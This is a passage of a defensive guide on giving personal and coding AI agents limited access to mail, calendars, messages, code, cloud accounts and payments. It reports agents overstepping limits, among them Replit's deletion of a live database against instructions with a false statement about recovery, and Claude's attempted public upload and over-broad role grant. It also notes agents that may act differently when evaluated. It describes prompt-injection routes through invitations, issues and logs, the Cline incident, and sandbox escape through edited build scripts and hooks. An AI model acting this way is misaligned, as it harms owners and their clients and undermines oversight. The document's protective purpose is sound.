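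She can set her calendar to show only invitations that she has accepted or that come from people she knows. This removes the easiest way for a stranger's invitation to reach the agent, but an agent that also reads her mail will probably find the invitation there.

Calendar entries reveal more than many owners realise, such as when their homes are empty and which clients they are negotiating with. The entries may also contain links that let people join the owners' video calls.

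Permission to edit the calendar can also let the agent send messages. If it creates an event and adds a guest, the calendar service can email the guest the title and description. A hijacked agent that can't send email could leak a client's budget by putting it in an event description and inviting the attacker. An agent could also disclose something by mistake on a shared calendar, since everyone who can open the calendar can see its events.

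For scheduling, the agent often needs to know only which hours are free. Google has a scope that reveals only this, so the agent sees neither private details nor text written by strangers. Microsoft's basic calendar scope leaves out descriptions and attachments but shows titles, which can contain private details and strangers' text. An agent with either scope can suggest times, and the developer can send the invitation herself.

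### Messages from people who expected no third reader

People often write more freely in private chats than in email, and they usually expect only the recipient to read their messages. In August 2026, ChatGPT became able to search a Mac user's Apple Messages conversations once the user grants access. *ChatGPT can now search years of your texts* (Sataua, 2026) reports that security experts worried most about the people users had exchanged messages with, who had never opted in. If the developer granted access, that one click could expose years of messages from her sister and her clients, none of whom would see a prompt.

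An agent with access to a phone's screen or notifications can read even encrypted messages, as Meta's Muse AI did with Signal messages in Reuters' tests. Signal encrypts a message so that only the sender's and recipient's devices can decrypt it, but the recipient's phone has to display it in readable form. Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker, called it "technologically reckless" to release agents with such broad access to people's devices, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta's Muse AI Accessed Signal Messages in Tests*.

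Signal responded within days by blocking screenshots by default on phones, with a pop-up that lets the user turn the block off, according to Antena 3's *Agenții AI pot ajunge la mesajele private*. Signal described its protections as incomplete and said it couldn't reliably offer similar ones on Macs. It urged Apple, Google and Microsoft to give app developers stronger ways to keep agents away from sensitive data, and to explain how their agents work. Signal was especially concerned about AI features built into the operating system, because the operating system controls the environment in which every app runs.

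Blocking screenshots doesn't stop an agent from reading notifications or files already on the device. GSMinfo's *ИИ-агент Meta прочитал переписку в Signal, к которой не имел доступа* therefore also recommends checking which apps have notification access on Android and setting Signal's notifications to hide the sender's name and the text. On an iPhone, the owner can exclude individual apps from Siri. On a Mac, she should review which programs have permission to record the screen or use accessibility tools, which can read the screen and operate other apps.

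She should do this even if she installs every update. IBTimes UK reports that on 16 November 2026 Apple released a test version of macOS that separates accessibility access from broader control of the device, but that permissions users had already granted stay in effect. An agent that received broad access in September may therefore keep it until the owner withdraws it.

Access to messages can also let an agent into her other accounts, because many services text their login codes. Recent versions of Android hide some codes from apps that read notifications, but an agent that can read the whole message history may still see them. Moving her recovery address to a separate mailbox doesn't protect an account she can recover by text message.

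The developer can't prevent a correspondent's agent from reading what she writes, even with disappearing messages, since the agent may copy the text before it vanishes. She can limit what her own agent sees by pasting in only the message she wants help with, after removing anything the sender would not want to share. This takes more time than connecting the app, but her agent doesn't see the rest of the conversation.

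## Development environments and infrastructure

A coding agent has to run commands to find out whether its changes work. To check a new delivery time on an online shop, for example, it starts a copy of the shop on the user's laptop and loads the page. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* points out that coding agents run these commands with the same permissions as their user. A user who allows commands without further limits therefore lets the agent do anything her account can do.

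### From the laptop to the client's shop

The agent's commands can open files that contain credentials. NVIDIA lists cloud logins, tokens in settings files stored with a project's code, and SSH keys, which let a user log in to a server without a password. Other secrets are in environment variables, which are named values that a program passes to the programs it starts.

Browser sessions are also at risk. After the developer logs in to a website, her browser stores a cookie that keeps her logged in. Browsers encrypt cookies, but malware running under her user account can often copy them anyway. If the website accepts a copied cookie, the attacker can get in without the password or the second login step.

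These credentials can lead from the laptop to production, which means the systems that real customers use:

1. The agent reads the instructions for a free code library, which tell it to run a setup script.
2. The script finds the login that the developer's cloud program saved on her disk.
3. It uses the login to list her servers and finds the client's shop.
4. It copies the customer database to an attacker and deletes the server.

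Dartmouth's *Securing Agentic Workflows* warns that one successful attack on a coding agent can do as much harm as a compromised developer machine. Credentials the agent can reach are dangerous even without an attacker, because an agent trying to clear a test database may find the login for the live one first and clear that instead.

### Why "allow Python" allows almost anything

An owner who gets tired of approval prompts can write an allow-rule, which lets matching commands run without a prompt. A rule for a command that only lists files is fairly harmless. A rule for Python is much riskier because Python is an interpreter, which runs whatever code it receives, and that code can delete folders, read keys, open network connections and start other commands. If the owner requires approval for the delete command but always allows Python, the agent can still delete a folder without approval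 by running one line of Python.

In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had an allow-rule, and Anthropic says that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Nearly all of these users appear to have written a broad rule, allowing either any command or an interpreter such as Python or Node, which runs JavaScript. Some may have run the agent in a sandbox, where a broad rule does less harm, but Anthropic doesn't say how many.

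In auto mode, Claude Code ignores such rules, and an automated reviewer checks the commands instead. The rules apply again when the user switches to another mode.

A list of forbidden commands has a similar weakness. The agent's software can inspect a command before it starts, but NVIDIA explains that it can't monitor or control what the resulting program does next. Attackers exploit this by calling a forbidden tool through a permitted one. Sandboxes instead rely on the operating system, which can restrict every program the command starts.

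### How a sandbox limits a command

Claude Code's built-in sandbox, as Anthropic documents it, works roughly like this when the agent runs a command:

1. **Files.** The operating system lets the command write only to the project folder, a temporary folder and any others the user has added. Some files in the project stay protected, such as the agent's own settings.
2. **Network.** The command has no direct connection to the internet. It has to go through a proxy outside the sandbox, which compares the address with a list of allowed sites. The list is empty at first.
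3. **Credentials.** The user can block named credential files and remove named environment variables. The proxy can also act as a credential proxy, so that the command sees only a placeholder.
4. **Other programs.** Anything the command starts has the same limits.

The default settings leave a large gap at the third step. A sandboxed command can read almost every file on the computer, including credential files, unless the developer blocks access to them, and there is no built-in list of files to block. If a hijacked agent runs a script to steal the developer's cloud login, the script can read the login but can't send it to an address that isn't on the list of allowed addresses. If the developer has also blocked the file that stores the login, the script can't read it.

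A developer who runs an agent in a sandbox needs to limit both its network access and where it can write files. If the network is open, a hijacked agent could send out any key it can read. Restricting the network isn't enough if the agent can write anywhere, because it could change a file that later runs outside the sandbox and gain network access that way.

Coding agents differ in whether they turn on a sandbox by default. Codex starts with one that blocks network access and limits writing to the workspace, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. Claude Code's sandbox is off until the user turns it on, and it doesn't support Windows directly. If a required component is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands without the sandbox, though a setting makes it refuse to start instead.

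When a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude Code may retry it outside. In manual mode it asks the user first, unless an allow-rule already covers the command. An old allow-rule for Python can therefore let a Python program run outside the sandbox without a prompt. Strict sandbox mode turns off these retries.

The sandbox covers only commands. Claude's tools for reading and editing files follow separate permission rules, so the agent may still be able to open a file that is blocked for commands. Extra programs that connect the agent to other services run outside the sandbox with the user's full permissions. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* therefore says this sandbox alone isn't enough for unattended work and recommends enclosing the whole agent.

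The developer can test the limits by asking the agent to write a file in her home folder and to open a website that isn't on the list. Both attempts should fail. Typing the commands herself isn't a reliable test, because Claude Code usually runs a user's own commands outside the sandbox.

A disposable copy also helps protect the project itself. Docker's *Isolation layers* describes a clone mode in which the agent edits a private copy of the project, and the user's original stays unchanged until she fetches the edits. Deleting the environment afterwards removes whatever the agent left there. NVIDIA recommends doing this regularly, because an old environment collects credentials and code from earlier jobs that an attacker could use. But Docker warns that in clone mode the agent can still read everything in the original project folder, including password files that the user never shares along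 with the code.

### Containers, virtual machines and remote services

An owner can isolate the whole agent by running it in a container, in a virtual machine or on a remote coding service. A container gives programs their own view of files and processes but shares the computer's kernel, the core of the operating system that enforces permissions. A virtual machine has its own kernel. A remote service runs the agent on the provider's computers.

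| Environment | What separates the agent from the laptop | What can still go wrong | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox for commands | Operating-system limits on each command | The agent's other tools work outside it | Low |
| Container | Separate files and processes, shared kernel | A kernel flaw, or a shared folder or key | Medium |
| Virtual machine | A separate kernel | A shared folder or key | Usually high |
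| Remote coding service | The provider's hardware | Access to connected accounts, or a breach at the provider | Very low |

NVIDIA recommends virtual machines because coding agents run arbitrary code, which could attack a shared kernel directly. The files and credentials a developer shares with the environment probably matter more than whether it is a virtual machine or a container. A virtual machine with access to her whole home folder is less safe than a container that holds one project and no credentials. In its guide to Docker's virtual machines, the University of Cambridge advises adding folders only when the agent needs them, and she can make an added folder read-only.

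Remote services can keep credentials away from the agent. Codex's cloud version first installs what the project needs, using network access and any secrets the user has supplied. It then removes the secrets and, by default, turns off internet access before the agent starts. Anthropic's cloud sessions keep the user's GitHub token outside the virtual machine and give the agent narrower credentials. Neither agent can read the developer's laptop, so a remote service is a good choice if she doesn't want to configure a sandbox. However, the provider stores her client's code.

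None of these environments protects what is inside it. OpenAI warns that if a user runs Codex in a container with Codex's own sandbox turned off, a malicious project can steal everything in the container, including the Codex login.

### What gets out anyway

If an environment has any network access, a hijacked agent may be able to send out whatever it can read there. Anthropic gives github.com as an example of an allowed site that is too broad, and an attacker can have an account there. Docker's *Security model* notes that its default list of allowed sites includes a wildcard for Google addresses that covers many services besides AI. A proxy may also be easy to mislead, since it often checks only the name of the site a program asks for, not the contents of the encrypted connection.

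OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes a further restriction that allows requests to fetch pages but blocks requests to upload data. This makes data theft harder but does not prevent it, because a request to fetch a page can include stolen text in the page's address.

By default, Docker's product lets programs in the virtual machine ask the laptop to log in to servers with the developer's SSH keys. A hijacked agent can therefore use the keys even though it can't copy them off the laptop, which is another case of the confused deputy problem. The developer should turn this feature off unless a job requires it.

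An attack can also escape a sandbox through the files an agent edits. Suppose a hijacked agent adds a line to the script that builds the shop's website. Inside the sandbox, the script can't read the developer's cloud login. That evening she builds the site herself, outside the sandbox, and the added line runs with her permissions and copies the login to the attacker, even though the sandbox worked as designed.

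Docker lists other files that can run code during ordinary work. They include editor settings that start a task when someone opens the project, instructions for automated tests, and Git hooks, which are scripts that run when a developer saves or sends changes. Hooks don't appear in the usual comparison of old and new code, so the developer has to check them separately. Codex and Claude Code protect the hooks in a project's main Git folder, but they can't protect every build script because they often need to edit those scripts.

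A user writing on Docker's blog admits that he had been checking results instead of individual file changes, and would not have noticed an altered hook. Docker has a product to sell, but the habit he describes is plausible. Docker advises treating files from the sandbox like a stranger's contribution and reviewing them before use. Developers can reduce this work by also running builds and tests in the sandbox, so that only code they have reviewed runs with their own credentials.

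### Packages, issues and README files

Much of the text in a software project comes from strangers. An issue is a bug report or request, which anyone can post if the project is public. A README is a file that explains how to install and use some code. Both often contain commands, so a malicious command doesn't look out of place. In an example from OpenAI, a user asks Codex to fix an issue that includes instructions to run a short script and report the output. The script sends information about the latest change to an attacker's server.

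Packages, which are bundles of other people's code, need extra care because many can run a script as soon as someone installs them. An agent that installs one may therefore run a stranger's code before reading any of it.

Something similar happened to users of Cline, a coding agent. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) gives the company's account. In December 2025, Cline set up an AI agent to sort incoming issues. Anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue and put a prompt injection in its title, and the agent could run commands. The agent had few permissions of its own, but its job shared temporary storage with the job that published new versions, and an attacker could use that storage to reach the publishing credentials.

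The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the flaw privately on 1 January 2026. Cline didn't act until Khan published it on 9 February, and then removed the agent within 30 minutes. While replacing its credentials, the company deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one active. On 17 February somebody used the exposed token to publish a version of Cline's command-line program that also installed OpenClaw on the user's computer.

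Cline withdrew the version after about eight hours. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026), citing the grith.ai blog, reports roughly 4,000 downloads, though one machine can account for several. Rizwan says the release contained no malicious code and nobody took user data. The attacker could just as easily have installed something that stole keys.

The agent that sorted issues was dangerous because it was connected to a more powerful job, even though its own permissions looked harmless. The developer could make the same mistake on a smaller scale by letting an agent that reads public bug reports share a folder with the script that publishes the shop.

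Cline had also checked that the old token was gone, but it relied on a management page that showed no active tokens. The company now tests the credential itself after revoking it. The developer should do the same by trying the old token and confirming that the service rejects it.

For her own projects, she can have the agent suggest new packages without installing them, then install the ones she accepts in an environment with no credentials. She should also pin each package to a specific version, so that a compromised release doesn't reach her automatically. Security fixes won't arrive automatically either, so she has to update the versions deliberately.

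### Ranking access to infrastructure

The following table ranks five infrastructure grants from least to most dangerous, assuming that the owner has set each one up separately.

| Grant | What a hijacked or mistaken agent could do | What limits the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Reading logs | Disclose customer details or secrets that the logs contain | Removing secrets from logs, no way to send data out |
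| Proposing a change | Hide harmful code in a proposal | A person reviews and merges it |
| Changing a test system | Break the test system or run up a bill | Invented data, a spending cap |
| Changing production | Take the shop offline, steal or destroy live data | A separate approval for each release, backups |
| Managing identities or backups | Create new logins, lock out the owner, destroy the means of recovery | Keeping this access from the agent |

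Logs, the records a server keeps of its activity, can contain email addresses and sometimes tokens, though they seem harmless. They are also untrusted content, because they include text that visitors typed. A stranger could enter instructions in an online shop's search box and wait for the developer's agent to read them in the log.

Letting an agent propose code changes is safer than letting it make them, but only if a proposal has no effect by itself. Many projects automatically test every proposed change, which means running the new code. If the tests have access to the password for the live database, an agent that can propose a change can also reach that database. The tests should use passwords that only work on test systems.

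OpenAI's main distinction is between proposing a change and deploying it, and it advises that an agent that can propose changes should not automatically be able to deploy them. In its example, a coding agent may inspect the code, run approved tests and draft a fix, but can't deploy the fix to production.

Managing identities ranks above changing production because one mistake can create lasting access. For example, an agent with this permission could create a second administrator account that still works after the owner revokes the agent's token. Backups are in the same row because the owner depends on them to recover from damage done with any of the permissions in the rows above.

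OpenAI warns that revoking an agent's credential doesn't stop work already underway, and that stopping a task may leave its tokens valid. So after an incident in a cloud account, the developer would have to stop the agent, revoke its tokens, and then look for any servers, scheduled jobs and logins the agent had created.

### Deletions and near misses

The best-known early accident of this kind happened in July 2025 on Replit, a service where people build and host software by describing what they want. Jason Lemkin, an investor testing it, reported that its agent had deleted his live database even though he had told it to change nothing. The agent also wrongly told him that he couldn't restore the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised, and the company began to separate test databases from live ones automatically.

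Models have improved greatly since then, so the case is weak evidence of how often a current agent would do this. It still illustrates two weak controls. The instruction to change nothing was only text, and the agent's statement about recovery was wrong.

Capable models still choose dangerous actions in more recent cases. In August 2026, Anthropic described three actions that its automated reviewer had blocked inside the company. In the first case, Claude couldn't upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. In the second, it tried to stop processes across about two thousand units of running software and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of AI chips. In the third, someone asked it to set up read-only access to billing, and it chose a role with full control of the cloud account.

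All three look like overreach, since the agent was pursuing a real task and there is no sign of an attacker. Anthropic selected them to show its reviewer working, so they don't show how often such attempts occur or how many get through. But tighter access limits would have stopped each one without a reviewer. The agent could have been given no access to the site where it tried to publish a report, no login for the account where it tried to end training jobs, and no right to assign the role it tried to hand out.

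### Five controls and why each is necessary

Testing and production are safer in separate cloud accounts. If an online shop keeps both in one account, a wrong name or a broad token can send a test command to the live shop. With separate accounts and logins, a command that uses the test login fails on the live shop, even if the agent has confused the two. The agent could still reach the live shop if the production login is also on the machine where it runs. Copying the live database into the test account also weakens the separation, because it puts customers' details in the less protected account.

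**Reviewed merges.** Code-hosting services can block a change from being merged into the main version of the code until someone with the right permission approves it. For this to constrain an agent, the agent needs its own login, without permission to approve changes or alter the rule. The owner of a one-person business is the only reviewer, so she should ask the agent for small changes, because she is unlikely to read two thousand lines properly.

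**Spending caps.** OpenAI lists runaway execution, in which an agent repeats an action and runs up costs, among the failures to test for. If a developer's agent starts 20 servers at $2 an hour each at 6 p.m. on Friday, and she doesn't notice until 8 a.m. on Monday, she owes 20 × $2 × 62 = $2,480. Many cloud budgets only send a warning, which she wouldn't read until Monday. Silverlock notes more generally that controls tuned to human speed may react too slowly to an agent. She should therefore look for a prepaid balance or a quota that limits how many servers an account can run. A cap that shuts everything down suits a test account but is dangerous for a live shop, where it could stop sales on a busy day.

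Backups need to be in a separate account whose login the agent can't find, to avoid a repeat of the April case, in which an agent deleted a company's backups along with its database. Ideally, the backup account fetches the copies itself, with read-only access to production, so that production holds no credential for the backups. Some storage services can also lock a copy until a set date, so that not even the owner can delete it, but until then the owner also can't remove a customer's data from it on request.

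With one backup a night, an accident in the evening destroys almost a whole day's orders. If the developer keeps backups for seven days but notices wrong prices only after ten, every remaining backup contains the wrong prices. She therefore has to keep some backups for longer than a problem is likely to go unnoticed.

A backup may be incomplete, or encrypted with a key that was only on the deleted server. The only way to find out is to restore it to an empty system, open the shop and look for a recent order. The test also shows how long recovery takes, which determines how many sales the client would lose. The agent shouldn't have access to the restored copy, because it contains real customer data.

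### The developer's laptop and cloud account

The developer should first remove the cloud login on her laptop that gives access to the client's shop. She can delete the saved file and sign in with two-step verification whenever she needs to change production, which takes perhaps a minute each time.

She then moves the agent into a virtual machine or a remote coding service and gives it a copy of one client's project. The copy contains passwords for the test system only. The agent can connect only to the model's provider and the site she downloads packages from.

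She creates a cloud test account with invented customers, where the agent may change anything and spend up to, say, $50 a month. The live shop stays in its own account, which the agent can't log in to. The backups go to a third account, and she keeps its password off the machines the agent uses. Switching the test servers off between jobs keeps the extra cost down.

When the client asks for a delivery time of five days, the agent edits the sentence in its copy of the code, runs the shop in the test account and proposes the change. The developer sees one altered line. If the agent has also changed a build script or added a package, she sees that too and asks why before merging anything. She then publishes the new version herself.

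A hijacked agent could still leak this client's code through an allowed site, spend the $50 or propose something harmful. It would have no direct way to reach the other clients' files, the live customer data or the backups. Its best remaining way to reach the shop is to propose something that she approves without reading it properly.

This arrangement is slower in an emergency. If the shop goes down at three in the morning, the agent can't repair it, and the client loses sales until the developer wakes up. Giving the agent full access to production would solve this but bring back the original danger. A narrower solution is a small program that holds the production login and only lets the agent restart the shop's server, at most twice a night. A hijacked agent could then interrupt the shop for a few minutes, but it couldn't use the program to read or delete anything.

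## A starting policy and rules for changing it

The developer has to decide how much power to give an agent over each of her accounts and devices, not only the live shop. She should write down her choices before she connects anything, because granting more access is usually the quickest way to finish an errand once it has started.

### Where to begin

The most cautious official advice is in the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) paper *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (May 2026), written by six cyber agencies in Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. After the gym incident in August, ASD gave individuals much the same advice and added that they shouldn't give an agent broad decision-making authority.

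The best argument for this position is that nobody can yet measure the danger well. The agencies say existing tests may give different results after minor changes in wording and only partly reproduce real conditions. Until tests and standards improve, they want organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. An owner who can't predict how an agent will fail can still choose jobs where failure would do little harm. The agencies also suggest asking whether a repetitive task needs an agent at all. For example, an ordinary mail filter can file receipts, and it doesn't follow instructions hidden in an email.

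The advice is hard to apply at home because almost everything in a personal mailbox is sensitive. The agencies also wrote it for organisations with staff who can monitor logs and plan for attacks. Official advice is unfinished even for organisations. In August the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), one of the six agencies, published advice that formal guidance will later replace, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*.

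Elizabeth Greenberg reports for the news site DIGIT that the NCSC also considers an agent "not ready for deployment" if its users can't understand, monitor or contain what it does. The developer can contain her agent, and containment is the part of the test that protects her when she has misunderstood the agent or isn't watching it. Requiring all three might rule out every personal agent, since she can't follow how a language model reaches a decision and has little time to watch it.

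Some experts would keep agents away from mail and money altogether. Hed Kovetz, who does this himself, told CBS News that leading companies rushed agents to market without enough security. The attorney Douglas J. Wood compared lending an agent a card to giving a bank robber the vault combination and telling him to steal only $100. When OpenAI launched an earlier product, ChatGPT agent, in July 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, warned against giving it broad permissions over an email account without oversight, because a malicious message could trick it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns users not to trust ChatGPT agent*.

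These experts are right that a single failure can do the most damage where mail and money are involved, and that an owner who refuses access gives up only some convenience. But the owner can limit access instead of refusing it entirely. A second mailbox with three clients' recent requests is much less dangerous than a ten-year archive, and an agent with a prepaid card can't lose more than the card's balance.

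Payment products have also become safer since the experts spoke. On 13 November OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Wallet, which requires a face or fingerprint check for every purchase and hides the card details from the agent, according to Engadget's *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI promises that cardholders keep their existing protections, which may address part of Wood's warning, but that promise doesn't settle who pays when the owner approves the wrong purchase.

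The makers of personal agents encourage broad access and add safeguards. Their best argument is that an owner can't always know in advance what the agent will need. Engadget reports an example from OpenAI in which a tester's Dot noticed that the tester had forgotten to bill a publication for an article, prepared the invoice, and sent it after the tester approved. The tester was unlikely to ask for an invoice they had forgotten about. In CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*, Altman compares using a Dot to delegating work to a chief of staff. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s Dots explained* concludes that personal agents work best with broad access.

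Many of these safeguards work only if owners understand their settings. Jason Aten, a columnist for Inc., found that Muse could read all his text messages, although he thought he had explicitly refused. A Meta executive replied that message syncing is opt-in, according to Engadget's *Don't let the adorable AI agents fool you*. Aten feels certain he never agreed, but he argues that even if he did click something, a product shouldn't surprise people this way.

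The settings can also be too coarse. Alexander Embiricos, who leads OpenAI's product team for businesses, admitted that Dots need "super granular" controls. The agents don't yet accept read-only access to cloud storage, according to Chaco Prensa's *OpenAI busca ampliar su nuevo asistente dots* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report. Embiricos also said that users had criticised the cautious early settings because the agent constantly asked for permission, and that OpenAI would adjust them. Makers are therefore under pressure to loosen the controls cautious owners rely on.

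Some owners accept the risk knowingly. Chris Franco, for example, lets agents search his Gmail. He argues that advertising platforms have collected people's data for 20 years and given them only better-targeted ads in return, whereas an agent does useful work with it. Only he can decide what his privacy is worth to him. But his comparison covers only the risk of disclosure, because an advertising platform couldn't send mail in his name or reset his passwords. His inbox also contains family matters, and his relatives may value their privacy differently.

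Matt Fredrikson, the founder of Gray Swan AI, takes a middle position. He gives his agents a fair amount of autonomy but monitors them closely with tools his company builds. The developer has no such tools, so she can't safely give her agent as much autonomy.

The agencies' starting point suits her best, provided she judges risk by the agent's access rather than by the task. Correcting a delivery time is low-risk when the agent works on a copy of the shop, but high-risk when it has the administrator login.

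### The developer's policy

The policy's five levels of access are "none", "read", "draft", "act after approval" and "act alone". At "read", the agent can look at things but not change them. At "draft", it prepares something that has no effect until the developer acts on it.

The biggest step is from "draft" to "act after approval". At the draft level, the agent has no credential that could complete the action, so someone who hijacks the agent can't complete it either. Once the agent can act after approval, it usually holds such a credential, and the approval prompt is the only barrier.

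| Grant | Starting level | Hard limit | Widen when | Withdraw when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mail | Draft | Read-only token for a second mailbox that receives three clients' mail; no web access | 100 drafts contain no serious error, and one more client agrees | A summary contains a payment detail or request that isn't in the visible email |
| Calendar | Read | A scope that shows only free and busy times | A job needs event titles, and strangers' invitations stay hidden | An update asks for permission to edit |
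| Messages | None | No access to notifications, the screen or message history | The product can open a single conversation, and the other person agrees | The agent mentions a message she didn't give it |
| Files | Read | Copies in one folder; originals and backups out of reach | A job needs another folder whose contents she could afford to leak | The agent opens anything outside the folder |
| Code | Draft | A copy of one client's project; a login that can't merge changes | She merges 20 small changes without correcting them | It changes a build script, hook or package without being asked |
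| Commands | Act alone | A virtual machine with no personal logins; access to a short list of sites | One job needs one more site | It tries to get around a block |
| Cloud | Act alone in the test account; none in production | Separate accounts, invented customers, a $50 cap | A routine job recurs, and a small program can do only that job | A server, login or cost appears that she can't explain |
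| Payments | Draft | No card in the product, or in any browser or shop account it can use | The same small purchase recurs, and a prepaid card can cover it | It buys anything or starts a trial without her approval |
| Password manager | None | The manager isn't installed where the agent runs | Never; she creates a separate login for one site instead | The agent uses that login for another purpose |

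Grants can be dangerous together even if each is harmless alone, so the developer divides them among three agents that share no memory or folders. An office agent handles mail, the calendar and files. It reads other people's text and private data, but it can't browse, send or change anything, and it shows its answers as plain text. A research agent compares prices on the web and is given no confidential information. The developer herself copies across the few facts that either agent needs.

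The coding agent is the hardest to fit into the policy. It reads packages written by strangers, has access to a client's code, and could leak that code through an allowed site or the test account. The developer has already removed the passwords and customer data, so she should ask the client how much harm a leak of the remaining code would do. If the harm would be serious, she installs the packages herself, leaves out the test account, and blocks every connection except the one to the model's provider.

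This policy can't be applied to some products, such as a Dot, which has its own browser. If the developer can't turn off browsing in her chosen product, she should start by giving the agent no access to her mail and paste in only individual emails whose exposure she could accept. If the product can't enforce read-only access to her cloud storage, she can give the agent a separate storage account that contains only copies of the files it needs.

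She can also give the agent written rules. Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot before letting it loose* recommends telling a Dot that a budget isn't permission to buy something and that approval of one message doesn't cover later ones. These rules are worth copying because they help prevent misunderstandings, but they don't replace anything in the hard limit column.

### Why each grant starts where it does

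The nine starting levels in the table are based on judgement, not measurement. Some are firmer than others, and another careful owner could choose differently.

**Mail.** Drafting keeps most of the benefit, because reading and sending a suggested reply takes much less time than writing one. The main mailbox should definitely stay closed, since it gives access to other accounts. Three clients is an arbitrary number, and she could start with one or five, as long as each has agreed.

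**Calendar.** The agent only needs to see free and busy times to suggest a meeting. This limit may be too strict for somebody whose calendar lists only dentist appointments and train times. It causes the developer little inconvenience, so she has no strong reason to start with more access.

**Messages.** The agent starts with no access, because the people she writes to haven't agreed to let it read their words and most products don't let her share only one conversation. This means it can't remind her to answer her sister. Someone who runs a business mainly through WhatsApp would lose more, and having a separate business number might justify starting with read access.

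**Files.** If she puts copies of her files in one folder, the agent can find a figure in an old quote without putting the original at risk. The main danger is a leak, so she has to choose carefully which files to copy. The case for giving the agent read access is moderately strong, and it depends on her keeping the folder small.

**Code.** The draft level is fairly clearly right for a shop that real customers use. Proposed changes are easy to compare with the old version, and a rejected proposal wastes only a few minutes. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* describes a somewhat looser default for business agents, which need a person's approval for write actions. The developer's draft level is stricter because the agent's login can't merge a change even with her approval.

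**Commands.** The agent can run commands on its own, even though it can't send an email, because a virtual machine that she can delete protects her better than reviewing each command would. A coding agent may run hundreds of commands a day, and in Anthropic's study of approval prompts, paid testers approved most of the dangerous ones. The protection is only as good as the machine's isolation, so without a sandbox or virtual machine the starting level should be none.

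**Cloud.** In the test account, the worst outcomes are a broken test shop, a $50 bill and a leak of code that the client has agreed to risk. In production, a single command could destroy a client's business, so the agent starts with no access there. This is the decision most likely to cost her money, because the agent can't repair an outage at night.

**Payments.** She asks the agent for a list with full prices, including shipping and any recurring charges, and then buys the item herself. This is a weak judgement, because ChatGPT Wallet makes a higher starting level defensible for small purchases. Before she moves to a higher level, she needs to remove the cards saved in her shop accounts. Tom's Guide says a Dot can also make approved purchases with those cards, and the fingerprint check applies to Wallet purchases.

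**Password manager.** This is the firmest of the nine judgements. Access to the password manager would let the agent into every account she has, including those set to "none". That is true even if the product hides the passwords from the model, as Dots and Muse do.

### What a clean record can prove

Many owners would raise these levels as the agent proves reliable. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend a version of this, which they call "progressive deployment" and "graduated autonomy". An organisation gives the agent little access at first, evaluates it continuously, and then expands or withdraws its access. Employers treat new human assistants the same way.

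This works reasonably well for mistakes. If the developer checks 100 drafts and finds no serious error, the rule of three puts the true rate of serious errors below about 3%, as long as later drafts are like the first hundred. She can also spot a mistake in a draft fairly easily, because she knows what she wanted to say.

For attacks, a clean record proves very little, because she may not have been attacked. Suppose her agent is one of two kinds. The good kind resists 99% of prompt injections and the bad kind resists only 50%. If the agent has met k independent attacks and resisted all of them, the record favours the good kind by this factor:

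strength of the evidence = (0.99 ÷ 0.50)ᵏ

After five attacks, the factor is about 30, which is strong evidence. With no attacks, it is exactly 1, so the record gives her no evidence about which kind of agent she has. The number of errands doesn't appear in the formula, so a thousand days without an attack are no more informative than one. She also doesn't know k, the number of attacks, because she wouldn't notice a hidden instruction that the agent ignored.

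A successful attack can be just as hard to see. If an agent had sent a stranger copies of a client's letters last month, its record might still look perfect to its owner. When she says nothing has gone wrong, she often means only that she hasn't noticed anything. Willison makes a similar distinction between the two problems and worries more about prompt injection than about accidental damage.

The developer can learn a little by attacking her own agent. OpenAI advises companies to test their safeguards with malicious instructions hidden in retrieved content. She could send the second mailbox an email with a paragraph in white text that asks the agent to include the word "pineapple" in its next summary. If the word appears, the agent follows strangers' instructions. Its absence shows only that the agent resisted one crude attempt or never saw the text.

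An agent's record is evidence about mistakes only for the setup that produced it. A different model may behave differently, and a newer one isn't always more obedient. The day before Dots launched, an OpenAI safety executive said the company would withhold its latest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar of staying within scope and authorization", CBS News reports. Altman called the model only "a little bit worse" on some evaluations. OpenAI deserves credit for testing this and holding the model back, but an owner whose product switches models automatically depends on the maker catching such a problem every time.

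The software around the model changes too. Zheng and colleagues describe an audit of OpenClaw's code that found an average of three to five new security issues per release over three months. A new task can matter as much as new software. They also cite an early audit in which OpenClaw, then called Clawdbot, behaved safely in 58.9% of cases overall but in none where the user's intention was ambiguous. Testing it only with clear requests would not have revealed that weakness. Similarly, Summer Yue's small test inbox never triggered the compaction she blamed for the deletions in her real inbox.

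The six agencies warn that agents may change their behaviour while somebody is evaluating them. An agent may therefore behave differently if its owner checks every draft during a trial month and then stops checking.

A clean record can justify giving the agent more of the same work, such as one more client's mail. If new access could lead to an outcome she couldn't recover from, a clean record isn't enough, and she needs a hard limit that would hold even if the agent had been hijacked on its first day.

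### How experienced users loosen control

In practice, people give agents more freedom over time. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, meaning that the agent never had to ask. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to more than 40%.

Experienced users also stepped in more often. People with around 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in around 9%. A turn is the agent's work from the user's message until it stops. Anthropic attributes the difference to beginners checking each action before it happens, while experienced users let the agent work and intervene when something needs correcting. The company concludes that requiring approval of every action would create friction "without necessarily producing safety benefits".

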